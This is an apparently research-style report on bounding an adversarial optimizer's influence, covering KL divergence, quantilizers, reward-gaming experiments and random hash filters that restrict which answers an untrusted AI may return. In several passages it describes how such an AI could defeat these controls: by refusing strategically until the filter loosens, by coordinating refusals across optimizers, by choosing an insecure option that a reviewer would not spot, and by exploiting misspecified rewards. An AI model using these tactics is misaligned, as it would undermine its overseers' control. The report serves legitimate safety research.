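A user who wants to limit harm also needs a safe reference. An optimizer with a divergence of zero behaves exactly like the reference, so if the reference often gives dangerous answers, the optimizer will too. A source of answers that the user already understands is therefore a better reference than one that only makes the number of bits small.

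### Utility as description length

In the earlier *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth connects optimization to bits differently, starting from the goal. He treats optimizing as making the world easier to describe in a particular code. An efficient code gives likely things shorter descriptions than unlikely ones, as Morse code uses one dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". If a code is designed for a world that probably contains a house at a certain spot, a finished house there takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of lumber, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description.

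The code depends on a model of the world, which we can call T for target. An efficient code for T describes outcome x in log₂(1/T(x)) bits. For any utility function u over a finite number of outcomes, we can build a suitable target by making T(x) proportional to 2^u(x), so that each extra unit of utility doubles the probability. The description of x then takes

log₂(1/T(x)) = constant − u(x) bits.

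Minimizing the average length of the description is therefore the same as maximizing expected utility.

The table uses the earlier choice between a steady 3 and an even gamble on 0 or 4 as an example. It gives the average description length in bits, first with the original utilities and then with every utility multiplied by ten.

| | Expected utility | Bits with utilities 0, 3, 4 | Bits with utilities 0, 30, 40 |
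|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 2.33 | 2.31 | 16.67 |
| Steady action | 3 | 1.64 | 10.00 |
| Gamble | 2 | 2.64 | 20.00 |

Fewer bits are better here, and this measure ranks the actions correctly, unlike Yudkowsky's count. But compared with a random draw, the steady action saves 0.67 bits on one scale and 6.67 on the other, even though both columns describe the same preferences, since a utility scale has no natural unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore objects that the "bits" are just relabeled units of utility, and that the translation isn't a useful way to measure optimization power.

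This criticism of the measure is decisive. Wentworth himself had noted that each utility function corresponds to a family of target distributions, one for every positive scale, but he was mainly interested in what the translation might reveal about goals. The average length of the description equals the entropy of the outcome plus the KL divergence between the actual distribution and the target, D(P‖T). So a utility maximizer is making the outcome more predictable and making the world resemble a particular model. D(P‖T) shrinks as the optimizer succeeds, whereas the divergence from the reference distribution usually grows.

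In the example, the steady action and the gamble are equally far from the target on the original scale, at 1.64 bits each. The gamble's description is exactly one bit longer because it includes the entropy of the coin toss that decides its outcome. If an optimizer can't change the entropy, it can only change how closely the outcome resembles the target. Wentworth also showed how to hold the entropy constant by adding variables to the description. If the choice is between flipping a coin and rolling a die, we can suppose that both always happen and the optimizer chooses only which result to use.

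When utility has no upper limit, the probabilities in T can add up to infinity. This happens, for example, if each additional paperclip is worth one unit and there could be any number of them. When a reader raised this problem, Wentworth suggested starting with a limit of n paperclips and letting n grow. The description of any given number of paperclips then becomes infinitely long, but describing seven always takes two bits fewer than describing five. Only the differences in length are meaningful, as is already the case with utility.

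The translation also requires a user facing an adversarial optimizer to know the optimizer's goal. The target T is that goal written as a set of probabilities, and the user can't calculate the length of the description without it. KL divergence from a reference was attractive because it didn't require this knowledge.

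## Capping how much likelier any single answer can become

KL divergence is an average, so a user who fears a few dangerous answers may prefer to limit the worst case. The worst-case ratio is the largest value of P(x)/R(x) over all answers x, where P(x) is the probability of x with the optimizer and R(x) is its probability under the reference distribution. If this ratio is at most 2^k, no answer has become more than 2^k times as likely, and we can call this limit a cap of k bits.

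The user doesn't know which answers are dangerous, so a cap on single answers would be of little use unless it also covered sets of them. It does. For any set of answers E, with each sum running over the answers in E,

P(E) = Σ P(x) ≤ Σ 2^k R(x)

= 2^k R(E).

In the example with a million strings, sixteen of them dangerous, a one-bit cap keeps the chance of a dangerous answer at or below 1 in 32,768. An optimizer that discards half the strings can reach that figure. The cap also covers every other way of choosing, including ones the user hasn't thought of.

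*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) treats the log of the worst-case ratio and the KL divergence as members of one family, indexed by a number called the order. KL divergence has order 1, and the log of the worst-case ratio has order infinity. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so capping the log ratio at k bits also keeps the KL divergence within k bits, but the reverse doesn't hold. The two are equal when the optimizer restricts the answer to some set without changing the relative probabilities inside it.

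The cap also applies to the consequences of an answer, provided that each answer has the same effects whichever process produced it. Wentworth's theorem requires the same condition. For the optimizer that always sends a 1 through noisy relays, the worst-case ratio falls from 2 (1 bit) to 1.8 (0.85 bits) after the first relay.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer keeps to a cap while still pursuing a goal. It needs a reference distribution over actions, a utility function and a fraction q, and it works in three steps:

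1. Rank the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, add up the actions' reference probabilities until they total q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Pick one of these actions at random, with the probabilities from step 2 divided by q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10% of the reference distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the reference, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximizer, which always picks the best action the reference could produce. No action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so the increase is capped at log₂(1/q) bits.

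Suppose a charity wants to raise money, and the reference is what human fundraisers do. They send letters 60% of the time (raising $100), hold a bake sale 30% of the time ($200), phone past donors 9% of the time ($500) and commit fraud 1% of the time ($5,000). The utility function counts only the money raised, so it omits the $6,000 that fraud eventually costs the charity.

| | Letters | Bake sale | Phone calls | Fraud | Average raised | Average hidden cost | Net |
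|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (q = 1) | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | $215 | $60 | $155 |
| q = 1/2 | 20% | 60% | 18% | 2% | $330 | $120 | $210 |
| q = 1/10 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | $950 | $600 | $350 |
| q = 1/100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | $5,000 | $6,000 | −$1,000 |

The hidden cost grows by exactly 1/q in each row. Taylor proved that it can never grow by more. If c(a) is the hidden cost of action a, and is never negative, then

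average cost with the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (R(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × average cost under the reference,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. The charity's cost reaches this limit because the only costly action also ranks highest. Nothing in the proof depends on who made the ranking, so an adversarial optimizer that ranked the actions could do no worse than put the costliest ones at the top. But it must not control the random pick.

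The table also shows that q can be too small. The charity does best at 1/10 and worst at 1/100, and it can't work out in advance which q is best without knowing the hidden cost.

How small q has to be depends on the reference. Suppose we want a robot to make coffee. If the reference is random signals to its motors, almost every action leaves the robot twitching on the floor. The quantilizer then achieves nothing until q is extremely small, which makes the cap extremely loose. If the reference is instead people steering the robot with a joystick, and they succeed half the time, the top quarter consists entirely of successes, so 2 bits are enough.

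In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its reference to the extent that it is more powerful. This is true of the guaranteed limit on danger. If one reference answer in a trillion solves a problem, a quantilizer needs about 40 bits to return a solution reliably, and a 40-bit cap also lets a dangerous answer become a trillion times likelier. The actual danger may rise much less, since it depends on how many dangerous answers rank near the top. Jermyn also finds that quantilizing takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The obvious method is to draw samples until one lands in the top fraction q, which takes about 1/q draws on average.

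### When a quantilizer gives the best guarantee

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal when we want a strategy that multiplies the average hidden cost by at most 1/q, whatever the cost function turns out to be. The proof assumes we know only that the cost is never negative and that its average under the reference is acceptable.

Such a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under R. If it did, a cost function that put all the cost on that action would break the limit. So each action has a maximum probability of R(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within these maximums by giving the best action its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

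The theorem therefore applies to a user who knows almost nothing about what could go wrong. Someone who knew that fraud was the only harmful action could forbid it, and would do better than any quantilizer.

The method relies on the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit worth 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of the same size, so that the average is zero. If the harmful half ranks higher on the utility function, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 picks only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. MIRI lists this among the method's limits, along with poor behavior over repeated decisions, where the cap compounds.

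Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover hidden benefits up to some maximum c. If the average hidden loss under the reference is at most k, then the average loss with the quantilizer is at most

(k + (1 − q)c) / q.

In the last example, k is 0, c is 1,000 and q is 1/2, so the formula gives a maximum loss of 1,000, which the quantilizer reaches. If hidden benefits have no maximum but harms do, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating the reference. If neither has a maximum, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

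Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated games in which the agent's reward differed from what the designer wanted. Recordings of human play served as the reference. In one game, the agent controlled a hopping robot and got its reward for leaning forward, but the designer wanted it to stay up and travel far. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to discourage. In the third, a car got its reward for moving right, but the designer wanted it to finish quickly.

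Agents trained to maximize the given reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the designer's standard. But the quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation. The one with q = 0.01 clearly did in the hopping game, while in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are less favorable than the abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines. They also don't match the theory well, since the guarantee applied only in pinball, one of the games where quantilizers did worse than imitation. One likely reason is that a real quantilizer has only samples from the reference and must learn to imitate the best of them. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% was about four games.

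Random picking can also protect an agent from faulty measurements. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that explores until it has visited every state, picks at random from the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold, and stays there. Suppose 1,010 states reach the threshold, 1,000 because their rewards really are high and 10 because of a bad sensor. If those 10 show the highest readings, a maximizer will settle in one of them, while the randomizing agent will do so only about 1% of the time.

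### What an average lets through

A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than a cap of the same number of bits on how much likelier any single answer can become. Suppose an event has probability 2^-100 under the reference distribution, the same as the chance that 100 fair coins all land heads. A one-bit cap lets that probability at most double, to 2^-99, which is still negligible.

Now suppose the limit is one bit of KL divergence. Let p be the event's probability under the reference and e its new probability. The optimizer spends the fewest bits on the event if it keeps everything else in the old proportions, and the divergence is then

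e log₂(e/p) + (1 − e) log₂((1 − e)/(1 − p)).

With p = 2^-100, this equals 1 when e is about 0.0109, or 1.1%. The event is then about 2^93.5 times likelier than before, which contributes 0.0109 × 93.5, or roughly 1.02 bits, to the average. The other 98.9% of the time, the answer is one that has become slightly less likely, which contributes about −0.02 bits.

An optimizer with one bit of KL divergence can behave just like the reference about 99 times in 100 and bring about a practically impossible event the rest of the time. This is possible because KL divergence averages the log of how much likelier each answer becomes, and the log grows slowly. Making an answer 2^93.5 times likelier counts as only 93.5 bits, which adds about one bit to the average if the optimizer gives that answer about once in 92 times.

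*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves a general bound. If the KL divergence is at most k bits, then

e ≤ (k + 1) / log₂(1/p).

To derive it, we can split up the logs in the earlier expression, which becomes

e log₂(1/p) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − p)) − h(e),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The middle term is never negative, and a coin's entropy is at most 1 bit. If the whole expression is at most k, then e log₂(1/p) is at most k + 1, and dividing by log₂(1/p) gives the bound.

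The table compares one-bit limits of both kinds for events of different rarity.

| Probability under the reference | Highest with a 1-bit worst-case ratio | Highest with 1 bit of KL divergence | General KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 2^-9 | 16.4% | 20% |
| 2^-20 | 2^-19 | 6.8% | 10% |
| 2^-40 | 2^-39 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 2^-100 | 2^-99 | 1.1% | 2% |

Between the first row and the last, the event becomes 2^90 times rarer under the reference, but the maximum probability that the KL limit allows falls only by a factor of 15. Making dangerous answers rarer under the reference therefore adds little protection for a user who relies on a KL limit.

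The general bound is loose for one bit, because a coin that lands heads 1% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.09 bits, not 1. In other cases it is almost exact. If an event has probability 2^-20, about one in a million, then 9 bits of KL divergence are enough to raise it to one half, and the formula also gives (9 + 1)/20, or one half. Capping the worst-case ratio at 9 bits would allow a probability of only about 0.05%.

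An optimizer with a low KL divergence isn't necessarily dangerous. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 also has a divergence of one bit, and it can at most double the chance of any outcome. But a KL limit alone permits both kinds of behavior, and an adversarial optimizer will choose the one that suits it.

KL divergence has the practical advantage that we can often estimate it from samples, because it is an average. No feasible number of samples would reveal that an answer's probability had risen from 2^-100 to 2^-60, even though that is a 40-bit increase. Testing the outputs therefore can't establish a worst-case cap, so a user who wants one has to get it from the way the procedure works, as with a quantilizer.

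### Three readings of the best of two

Suppose we draw two answers at random from the reference distribution and keep the one that ranks higher. This counts as one bit of optimization only if we measure it by the worst-case ratio.

Let u be the proportion of the reference distribution that is at least as good as a given answer, so u = 0.01 marks the edge of the top 1%. Assume there are no ties and so many possible answers that we can treat u as continuous. For a single random draw, u is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the better of two draws, the probability density at u is 2(1 − u), because either draw could be the one at u, and the other is worse with probability 1 − u.

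Yudkowsky's score for an answer is log₂(1/u). A single draw averages

∫ log₂(1/u) du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits,

where all the integrals run from 0 to 1. (With only eight possible answers the average was 1.1 bits, and it approaches 1.44 as their number grows.) The better of two averages

∫ 2(1 − u) log₂(1/u) du = 1.5/ln 2 ≈ 2.16 bits.

For the KL divergence, the reference density is 1 everywhere, so the answer at u has become 2(1 − u) times as likely. The average log of this factor is

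∫ 2(1 − u) log₂(2(1 − u)) du = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

The worst-case ratio is the largest value of 2(1 − u). It approaches 2 for the very best answers, which gives 1 bit.

| | Yudkowsky's score, on average | KL divergence | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 1.44 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two draws | 2.16 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Random pick from the top half | 2.44 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

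The last row is a quantilizer with q = 1/2. It has the same cap as the better of two draws but a higher average score, as the optimality theorem predicts if we treat the score as the utility. The better of two draws scores lower because it still returns an answer from the bottom half a quarter of the time.

The three numbers get closer in relative terms as the number of draws increases. The best of 1,024 draws averages 10.83 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, with a KL divergence of 8.56 bits and a worst-case ratio of 10 bits.

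The worst-case figure doesn't depend on the ranking. We can keep an answer only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. The cap of log₂ n bits therefore holds even if an adversarial optimizer chooses among the draws by its own criteria, provided it didn't influence the draws.

### Short strategies and deliberate choices

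One author on an online forum argued that quantilizers offer nothing new, because a quantilizer is effectively a perfect optimizer limited to strategies at most log₂(1/q) bits long. Researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the author concluded that quantilizers are a failure.

The argument assumes that strategies are something like computer programs and that the reference distribution writes them at random. Write n for log₂(1/q). The claim then has two halves:

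- Random writing produces any particular strategy of n bits with a probability of about 2^-n. If that strategy is the best of its length, everything in the top 2^-n of the distribution is at least as good, so a quantilizer does at least as well as the restricted optimizer.
- In the other direction, imagine a long list of strategies that a fixed random-number program generates. About one in 2^n of them belongs to the top 2^-n, so the first of these should appear within roughly the first 2^n entries. Its position on the list takes about n bits to write down. The restricted optimizer can name that position, and so it does at least as well as the quantilizer's weakest pick.

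Both halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, which cover things like the random-number program itself. The author treats this constant as minor, which is reasonable when comparing performance but less so when assessing safety, because 20 extra bits raise the cap by a factor of about a million.

The argument also compares the two only on how well they achieve the stated goal, and the route planner example shows what that leaves out. Sixteen of the planner's 1,024 equally likely routes tie for fastest, and one of those 16 passes the shop. A quantilizer with q = 1/64 picks at random from the 16, so its route passes the shop 1 time in 16. The corresponding optimizer can send only 6 binary digits, enough to name one of 64 routes on an agreed list.

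If someone draws up the list at random, the route past the shop is on it with probability 64/1,024, also 1 in 16, so the ratio bound matches, as the forum argument would suggest. But once the list is fixed with that route on it, an optimizer that favors the shop picks the route on every trip, while the quantilizer still passes the shop only 1 time in 16. If the optimizer helped to write the list, the route is certain to be on it.

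The equivalence therefore seems roughly right about power, but it doesn't seem to justify dismissing quantilizers. They protect against hidden costs by picking at random from the top set, and a limit on length doesn't make the pick random.

The argument does give a good reason not to use randomly written programs as the reference. Some short programs may do a great deal of harm, for example by starting an unrestricted optimizer, and random writing gives every short program a fairly high probability. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if its reference distribution makes doing so very unlikely. A distribution based on human actions might do that, and there is no reason to think that an action's probability under it depends mainly on program length.

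### Advice about a secret

A parallel result in cryptography limits how much a short leak can help someone guess a secret. With k bits of advice, the chance of guessing correctly is at most 2^k times the chance without it. This holds even if the adviser knows the secret and chooses the most helpful advice possible.

To prove this, suppose a guesser with no adviser tosses k coins and treats the results as k bits of advice. They match the real advice with probability 2^-k, and when they do, the guesser does as well as if the adviser had helped. So k bits of advice can multiply the chance of success by at most 2^k. For a random four-digit PIN, 3 bits of advice raise the chance of a correct first guess from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000.

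An optimizer that sends its user k binary digits is in the same position as the adviser. However the user acts on the digits, no result is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be if the digits were random. The reference distribution here is what the user would do with random digits, so the limit is reassuring only if random digits would be safe.

The advice bound depends on limiting the length of the message, not the average information in it. Suppose the secret is a random string of 100 binary digits, and the adviser reveals all of it 1% of the time, at random, and otherwise says nothing. On average the adviser gives away one bit, but the guesser succeeds at least 1% of the time. *Learners that Use Little Information* proves a version of its bound for this situation, which limits the guesser's chance to at most 2%. If every message had to be a single bit, the guesser's chance could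 not exceed 2^-99.

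## Counting the answers left for the optimizer to choose from

The limit on advice depends on how many messages the adviser could have sent, whichever one it does send. We can judge an optimizer in the same way, by counting the acceptable answers it could have returned. If it can choose among n of them, its room for a second aim is

log₂ n bits.

An optimizer that can return any of the 1,048,576 strings has 20 bits of choice. With two strings available it has 1 bit, and with one it has none. A reader of *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that refusing is also an option, so an optimizer that can either return the only acceptable answer or refuse still has 1 bit.

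This count doesn't depend on how good the answer is. The route planner has 4 bits of room when 16 routes tie for fastest but only 1 bit when two do, even though the user scores the route higher in the second case. So an answer can be very hard to match by luck even when the optimizer had almost no choice about which answer to give.

A low count isn't enough to make an answer safe. If the user accepts only 20-bit strings that begin with 19 zeros, the optimizer has two strings to choose from, or 1 bit. But if one of them is dangerous, an adversarial optimizer will return it every time. The count limits the danger only if the user chooses at random which answers remain.

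### A random filter

Let S be the set of acceptable answers and D the set of dangerous answers in S, and let |S| and |D| be the sizes of these sets. Fischer modeled his proposal on the proof-of-work puzzles that blockchains use. The user picks a number m and draws a random filter that keeps each answer with probability 1/m. The optimizer must find an answer that passes both the user's test and the filter. The user can check whether an answer passes both without knowing which answers are dangerous.

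The filter's decisions need only be pairwise independent. This means that learning that it kept one answer doesn't change the probability that it kept any other particular answer, although its decisions about larger groups may be linked. Two limits follow:

- The probability that the filter keeps at least one dangerous answer is at most |D|/m.
- The probability that the filter keeps no acceptable answer is at most m/|S|.

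The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The filter keeps each of the |D| dangerous answers with probability 1/m, so the probability that it keeps at least one is at most |D|/m. This holds even if the filter's decisions about different answers aren't independent.

The limit on finding no answer comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Let N be the number of acceptable answers that the filter keeps. Its average is μ = |S|/m. Each acceptable answer adds 1 to N with probability 1/m and otherwise adds nothing, so it contributes a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of (1/m)(1 − 1/m). Variances add when the decisions are pairwise independent, which gives

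Var(N) = |S| (1/m)(1 − 1/m) ≤ μ.

Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity lies at least a distance t from its average with probability at most its variance divided by t². If N is zero, it lies a distance μ from its average. Therefore

P(N = 0) ≤ Var(N)/μ² ≤ 1/μ = m/|S|.

In the example with a million strings, |S| is 1,048,576 and |D| is 16. The table shows what different filters achieve.

| m | Strings left, on average | Room in bits | Chance that a dangerous string is left | Chance that no string is left |
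|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16,384 | 14 | at most 1 in 4 | at most 1 in 16,384 |
| 4,096 | 256 | 8 | at most 1 in 256 | at most 1 in 256 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | at most 1 in 4,096 | at most 1 in 16 |
| 524,288 | 2 | 1 | at most 1 in 32,768 | at most 1 in 2 |

With m = 4,096, about 256 strings remain and each kind of failure has a probability of at most 1 in 256. This m minimizes the sum of the two limits. In general, the sum is smallest when m is the square root of |D| × |S|, where it equals twice the square root of the base rate. If one acceptable answer in a trillion were dangerous, the user could limit the probability of each failure to one in a million.

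With m = 524,288, about two strings remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 1 in 32,768. The optimizer's one bit lets it choose between two random strings, but not set a digit of its choosing. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the chance of having no answer at all is at most 1 in 2. The actual chance may be lower, since a filter that decided independently about every string would leave none about 13.5% of the time. Even so, a user who wants to leave the optimizer very little choice should expect to go without an answer fairly often.

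Each limit on danger is the average number of strings left, |S|/m, multiplied by the base rate, |D|/|S|. Each extra bit of room doubles the average number of strings left, so at a fixed base rate it also doubles the limit.

### Hashing

A filter that decides independently about every string would take a very long description. Thorup (2015) notes in *High Speed Hashing for Integers and Strings* that a truly random function needs separate random digits for every possible input. With m = 4,096, each string needs 12 binary digits, so about a million (2^20) strings need about 12.6 million. That total doubles with each binary digit added to the length of the strings.

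Pairwise independence requires far fewer coin tosses. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 18*, gives a construction that amounts to a series of parity checks. Each check uses one coin toss for each of the 20 positions in the string to decide whether to include it, and one more to decide whether the included digits must add up to an even or an odd number. Because of the last toss, any given string passes with probability 1/2. Two different strings differ in at least one position, and the toss for that position decides whether their sums are both even or both odd, which happens half the time. Both strings therefore pass with probability 1/4, just as if the decisions were independent. Twelve such checks keep each string with probability 1/4,096 and require 12 × 21 = 252 coin tosses.

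These methods come from universal hashing, which Larry Carter and Mark Wegman introduced in the 1970s for storing data in tables. A hash function assigns each item to one of m lists, and lookup is fast when few items share a list. Fast lookup only requires that any two items land in the same list with probability at most about 1/m. Thorup shows why that weaker property isn't enough for random sampling. One very fast method multiplies every item by a random odd number, so it always sends 0 to list 0. A filter that kept the items in list 0 would keep the string of twenty zeros every time, and if that string were dangerous, the limit of |D|/m would fail.

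Thorup uses Chebyshev's inequality to show that the number of survivors, N, lies within q√μ of its average μ except with probability at most 1/q². Sampling uses the same bound. When the average is 256, the filter leaves between 192 and 320 strings with probability at least 15/16, which gives the optimizer between about 7.6 and 8.3 bits of room. When the average is 2, the number varies much more in relative terms, so a user who planned for one bit of room may allow two or more. The limit on dangerous strings already allows for this variation because it covers every dangerous string that gets through, however many harmless ones come with it.

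### Isolating a single answer

Computer scientists used random filters to leave a single solution long before anyone proposed them as a safety measure. No efficient method is known for some search problems, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that knowing in advance that such a problem has at most one solution wouldn't help much. A random filter can often reduce many solutions to exactly one, so an efficient method for problems with a single solution would give an efficient randomized method for all of them.

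Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (2008), in *The Pursuit of Uniqueness*, retell the proof in stages. If there are w solutions and the filter keeps each independently with probability 1/w, exactly one remains with probability

(1 − 1/w)^(w−1) ≥ 1/e, or about 37%.

With only pairwise independence, we can still get a useful guarantee. A particular solution survives with probability 1/m, and it survives together with any other particular solution with probability 1/m². There are |S| − 1 others, so by the union bound it survives alone with probability at least 1/m − (|S| − 1)/m². Adding this up over all the solutions gives

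P(exactly one is left) ≥ μ(1 − μ),

where μ is again |S|/m. If m is between two and four times |S|, then μ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and the probability is at least 3/16. Bun bounds the two factors separately and gets 1/8, the figure usually quoted. This is the isolation lemma. For the million strings with m = 2,097,152, it guarantees a single survivor at least a quarter of the time, while a dangerous string survives at most once in 131,072 tries.

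Using the lemma requires a rough estimate of the number of solutions. Without one, the standard procedure guesses a power of two at random. For strings of n digits, it chooses among n powers, so it leaves exactly one solution with probability at least 1/(8n), which is 1 in 160 for 20 digits. In *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?*, Dell, Kabanets and colleagues found that a natural class of methods that treat the problem as a black box can't improve this probability by more than a constant factor. They also proved that if any efficient method succeeded more than two thirds of the time, circuits of modest size could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which they consider unlikely.

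This is a serious obstacle for a user who insists on exactly one survivor, but less of one for a user who can tolerate a few hundred. If only 65,536 strings had been acceptable in the example, a filter with m = 4,096 would have left about 16 instead of 256. The upper limit on the chance of having no answer would have risen to 1 in 16, and the limit on dangerous strings would not have changed.

If exactly two answers are left, the user can also remove the optimizer's remaining choice by asking for both in alphabetical order, so that only one reply is correct. Aharonov and colleagues describe this trick. The user can then toss a coin to decide which answer to use. But the user has to know that there are only two, because if there were three, the optimizer could choose which one to leave out.

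The alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea of isolation to a hostile AI in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He later concluded that his overall scheme, which relied on rewards and punishments to make the AI cooperate, doesn't work.

### Restriction and quantilization

When a filter leaves exactly one acceptable answer, the optimizer can return that answer or nothing. If the filter passes or blocks each answer independently, every acceptable answer is equally likely to be the survivor, so the user gets a random draw from S. A quantilizer does the same if its reference distribution is uniform and its top fraction q consists of exactly the acceptable answers. For this reason, *How to safely use an optimizer* describes the filter as an approximation to a quantilizer. It is only an approximation because the filter may not leave exactly one acceptable answer. With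 m = |S| and independent filtering, it leaves none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26%.

Looser filters also give a guarantee like a quantilizer's. The user can receive a particular answer only if the filter keeps it, which happens with probability 1/m. That is |S|/m times its probability in a random draw from the acceptable answers, so the worst-case cap is log₂(|S|/m) bits, the same as the optimizer's room when we measure it by the average number of answers left. If costs are never negative, the average hidden cost is then at most |S|/m times that of a random acceptable answer. With m = 524,288, the optimizer can at most double the average cost of a random acceptable string. This is useful if harm comes in degrees, because the user doesn't have to draw a line between dangerous and harmless answers.

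The two methods differ most in who does the searching. Suppose the answers are strings of 60 binary digits, and 2^20 of these strings are acceptable. A quantilizer that draws random strings until it finds an acceptable one needs about 2^40 draws, or roughly a trillion. With a filter, the untrusted optimizer does the search, possibly by a much faster method, and the user only has to check the result.

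However, the filter makes the optimizer's task harder. To leave about one of those 2^20 answers, it must reject all but a millionth of them, so an optimizer that could search only by trial and error would need about a million times as many tries. Fischer suggests that a weaker filter might be enough for an optimizer of limited ability, because the dangerous answers that remained might be too hard for it to find. This assumes that, as the filter tightens, the difficulty of finding acceptable answers doesn't grow faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones. He hadn't examined this assumption in detail. Relying on the optimizer's limited ability also gives up the method's main attraction, which is that the limit of |D|/m holds however capable the optimizer is.

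A uniform reference may be a poor choice when most answers that pass the test are strange ones no person would have written. The filter can imitate a quantilizer with a different reference by keeping each answer with a probability proportional to its probability under that reference. In a hashing scheme, this means giving each answer its own threshold and keeping the answer if its hash falls below it.

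### What the guarantee requires

The dangerous answers must be far rarer than the acceptable ones. Suppose the user makes the test stricter until only 64 strings pass, including all 16 dangerous ones. The two limits then add up to 16/m + m/64, which is never less than 1, so no choice of m guarantees both safety and an answer. A strict test can easily have this effect if the dangerous answers are also very good by the user's standard. Fischer therefore advises setting the standard so that most answers that meet it are safe.

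He expects D to be small because he thinks answers that strongly serve some other goal must be rare, though whether this is true in practice is disputed. The user also has to choose an m well above |D| and well below |S| without knowing |D|. If |D| and |S| differ by many orders of magnitude, as he expects, a rough choice would do. He suggests estimating |S| from easier problems with known solutions.

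The filter must also be random, and the optimizer must have no influence over it. The optimizer has to see the filter to find an answer that passes, but the user should draw the filter only after settling the question and the test. An optimizer that could set the parity checks could make any string pass all twelve by choosing "even" or "odd" for each check to suit that string.

An optimizer can also influence the filter by refusing to answer. If it reports that nothing passes, the user may try again with a smaller m, which lets more strings through. An adversarial optimizer could keep refusing until a dangerous string gets through. Suppose the user starts at m = 524,288, then halves m and draws a new filter after each refusal. When m reaches 16, the filter keeps one dangerous string on average.

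The user can limit the damage by deciding in advance where to stop. If the lowest permitted m is 4,096, the chance that any of the eight filters keeps a dangerous string is at most

16/524,288 + 16/262,144 + … + 16/4,096 < 1/128.

This is about twice the limit for a single filter with m = 4,096. As another precaution, Fischer suggests putting the same question to several different optimizers. If one of them finds an answer that passes, the user knows that the others either couldn't find it or were holding it back. But he adds that this wouldn't work if every optimizer above a certain level of ability settled on the same strategy of refusing.

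## Choosing between two strings and setting one bit of a string

A random filter that leaves two acceptable answers gives the optimizer one bit of choice. In the 2024 discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern argued that one bit of choice could still allow serious harm. Suppose the answer is a long plan, and one of its decisions has two common options that serve the user's purpose about equally well, but only one is secure. An optimizer that controls only this decision can pick the insecure option every time and give true reasons for it. A reviewer could read the whole plan and find nothing suspicious.

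Another reader replied that this example gives the optimizer an important bit rather than a random one, and that this should count as far more than one bit of adversarial optimization. When the filter leaves two strings, the optimizer can return either of them, but it can't pick a digit within a string and set it. Fischer agreed and added that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it looks.

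The distinction is correct, but nobody in the discussion calculated how much it matters. The four cases below calculate that with elementary probability. The cases and their bounds are original to this report.

### Four kinds of freedom

In each case, the answer is a string of n binary digits, and all 2^n strings are equally likely under the reference distribution. Each digit can stand for a decision between two options.

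- Two random strings: chance draws two strings independently, and the optimizer returns whichever it prefers. As with any choice between two random draws, the worst-case ratio is at most 2. Fischer's filter approximates this case when it leaves two answers.
- A fixed position: chance draws every digit except one, whose position doesn't depend on the draw. The optimizer sees the other digits and then sets this one. It can return a particular string only if the n − 1 random digits match it, which has a probability of 2/2^n. The ratio is again at most 2.
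- A free flip: chance draws a whole string, and the optimizer may flip any one digit or leave the string alone, so it has n + 1 options. It can return a particular string only if chance drew that string or one of the n strings that differ from it in one digit. The ratio is at most n + 1, which is a cap of log₂(n + 1) bits.
- Two strings of its own: the optimizer writes both strings and then returns one. It can make both of them dangerous, so the user gains nothing by tossing a coin between them. Any string it likes can become certain, which is a ratio of 2^n. This is no bound at all, because an optimizer free to return any string could do no more.

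For strings of 20 digits, the limits are as follows.

| | Options | Limit on the ratio | Cap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random strings | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A fixed position | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A free flip | 21 | 21 | 4.4 |
| Two strings of its own | 2 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

In Gwern's example, a single digit decides whether the string is dangerous, so the base rate is 1/2. An optimizer choosing between two random strings fails only if that digit is safe in both, which happens one time in four, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. An optimizer that controls a fixed position succeeds every time if that position holds the decisive digit. An optimizer with a free flip also succeeds every time, since it can flip the decisive digit if needed.

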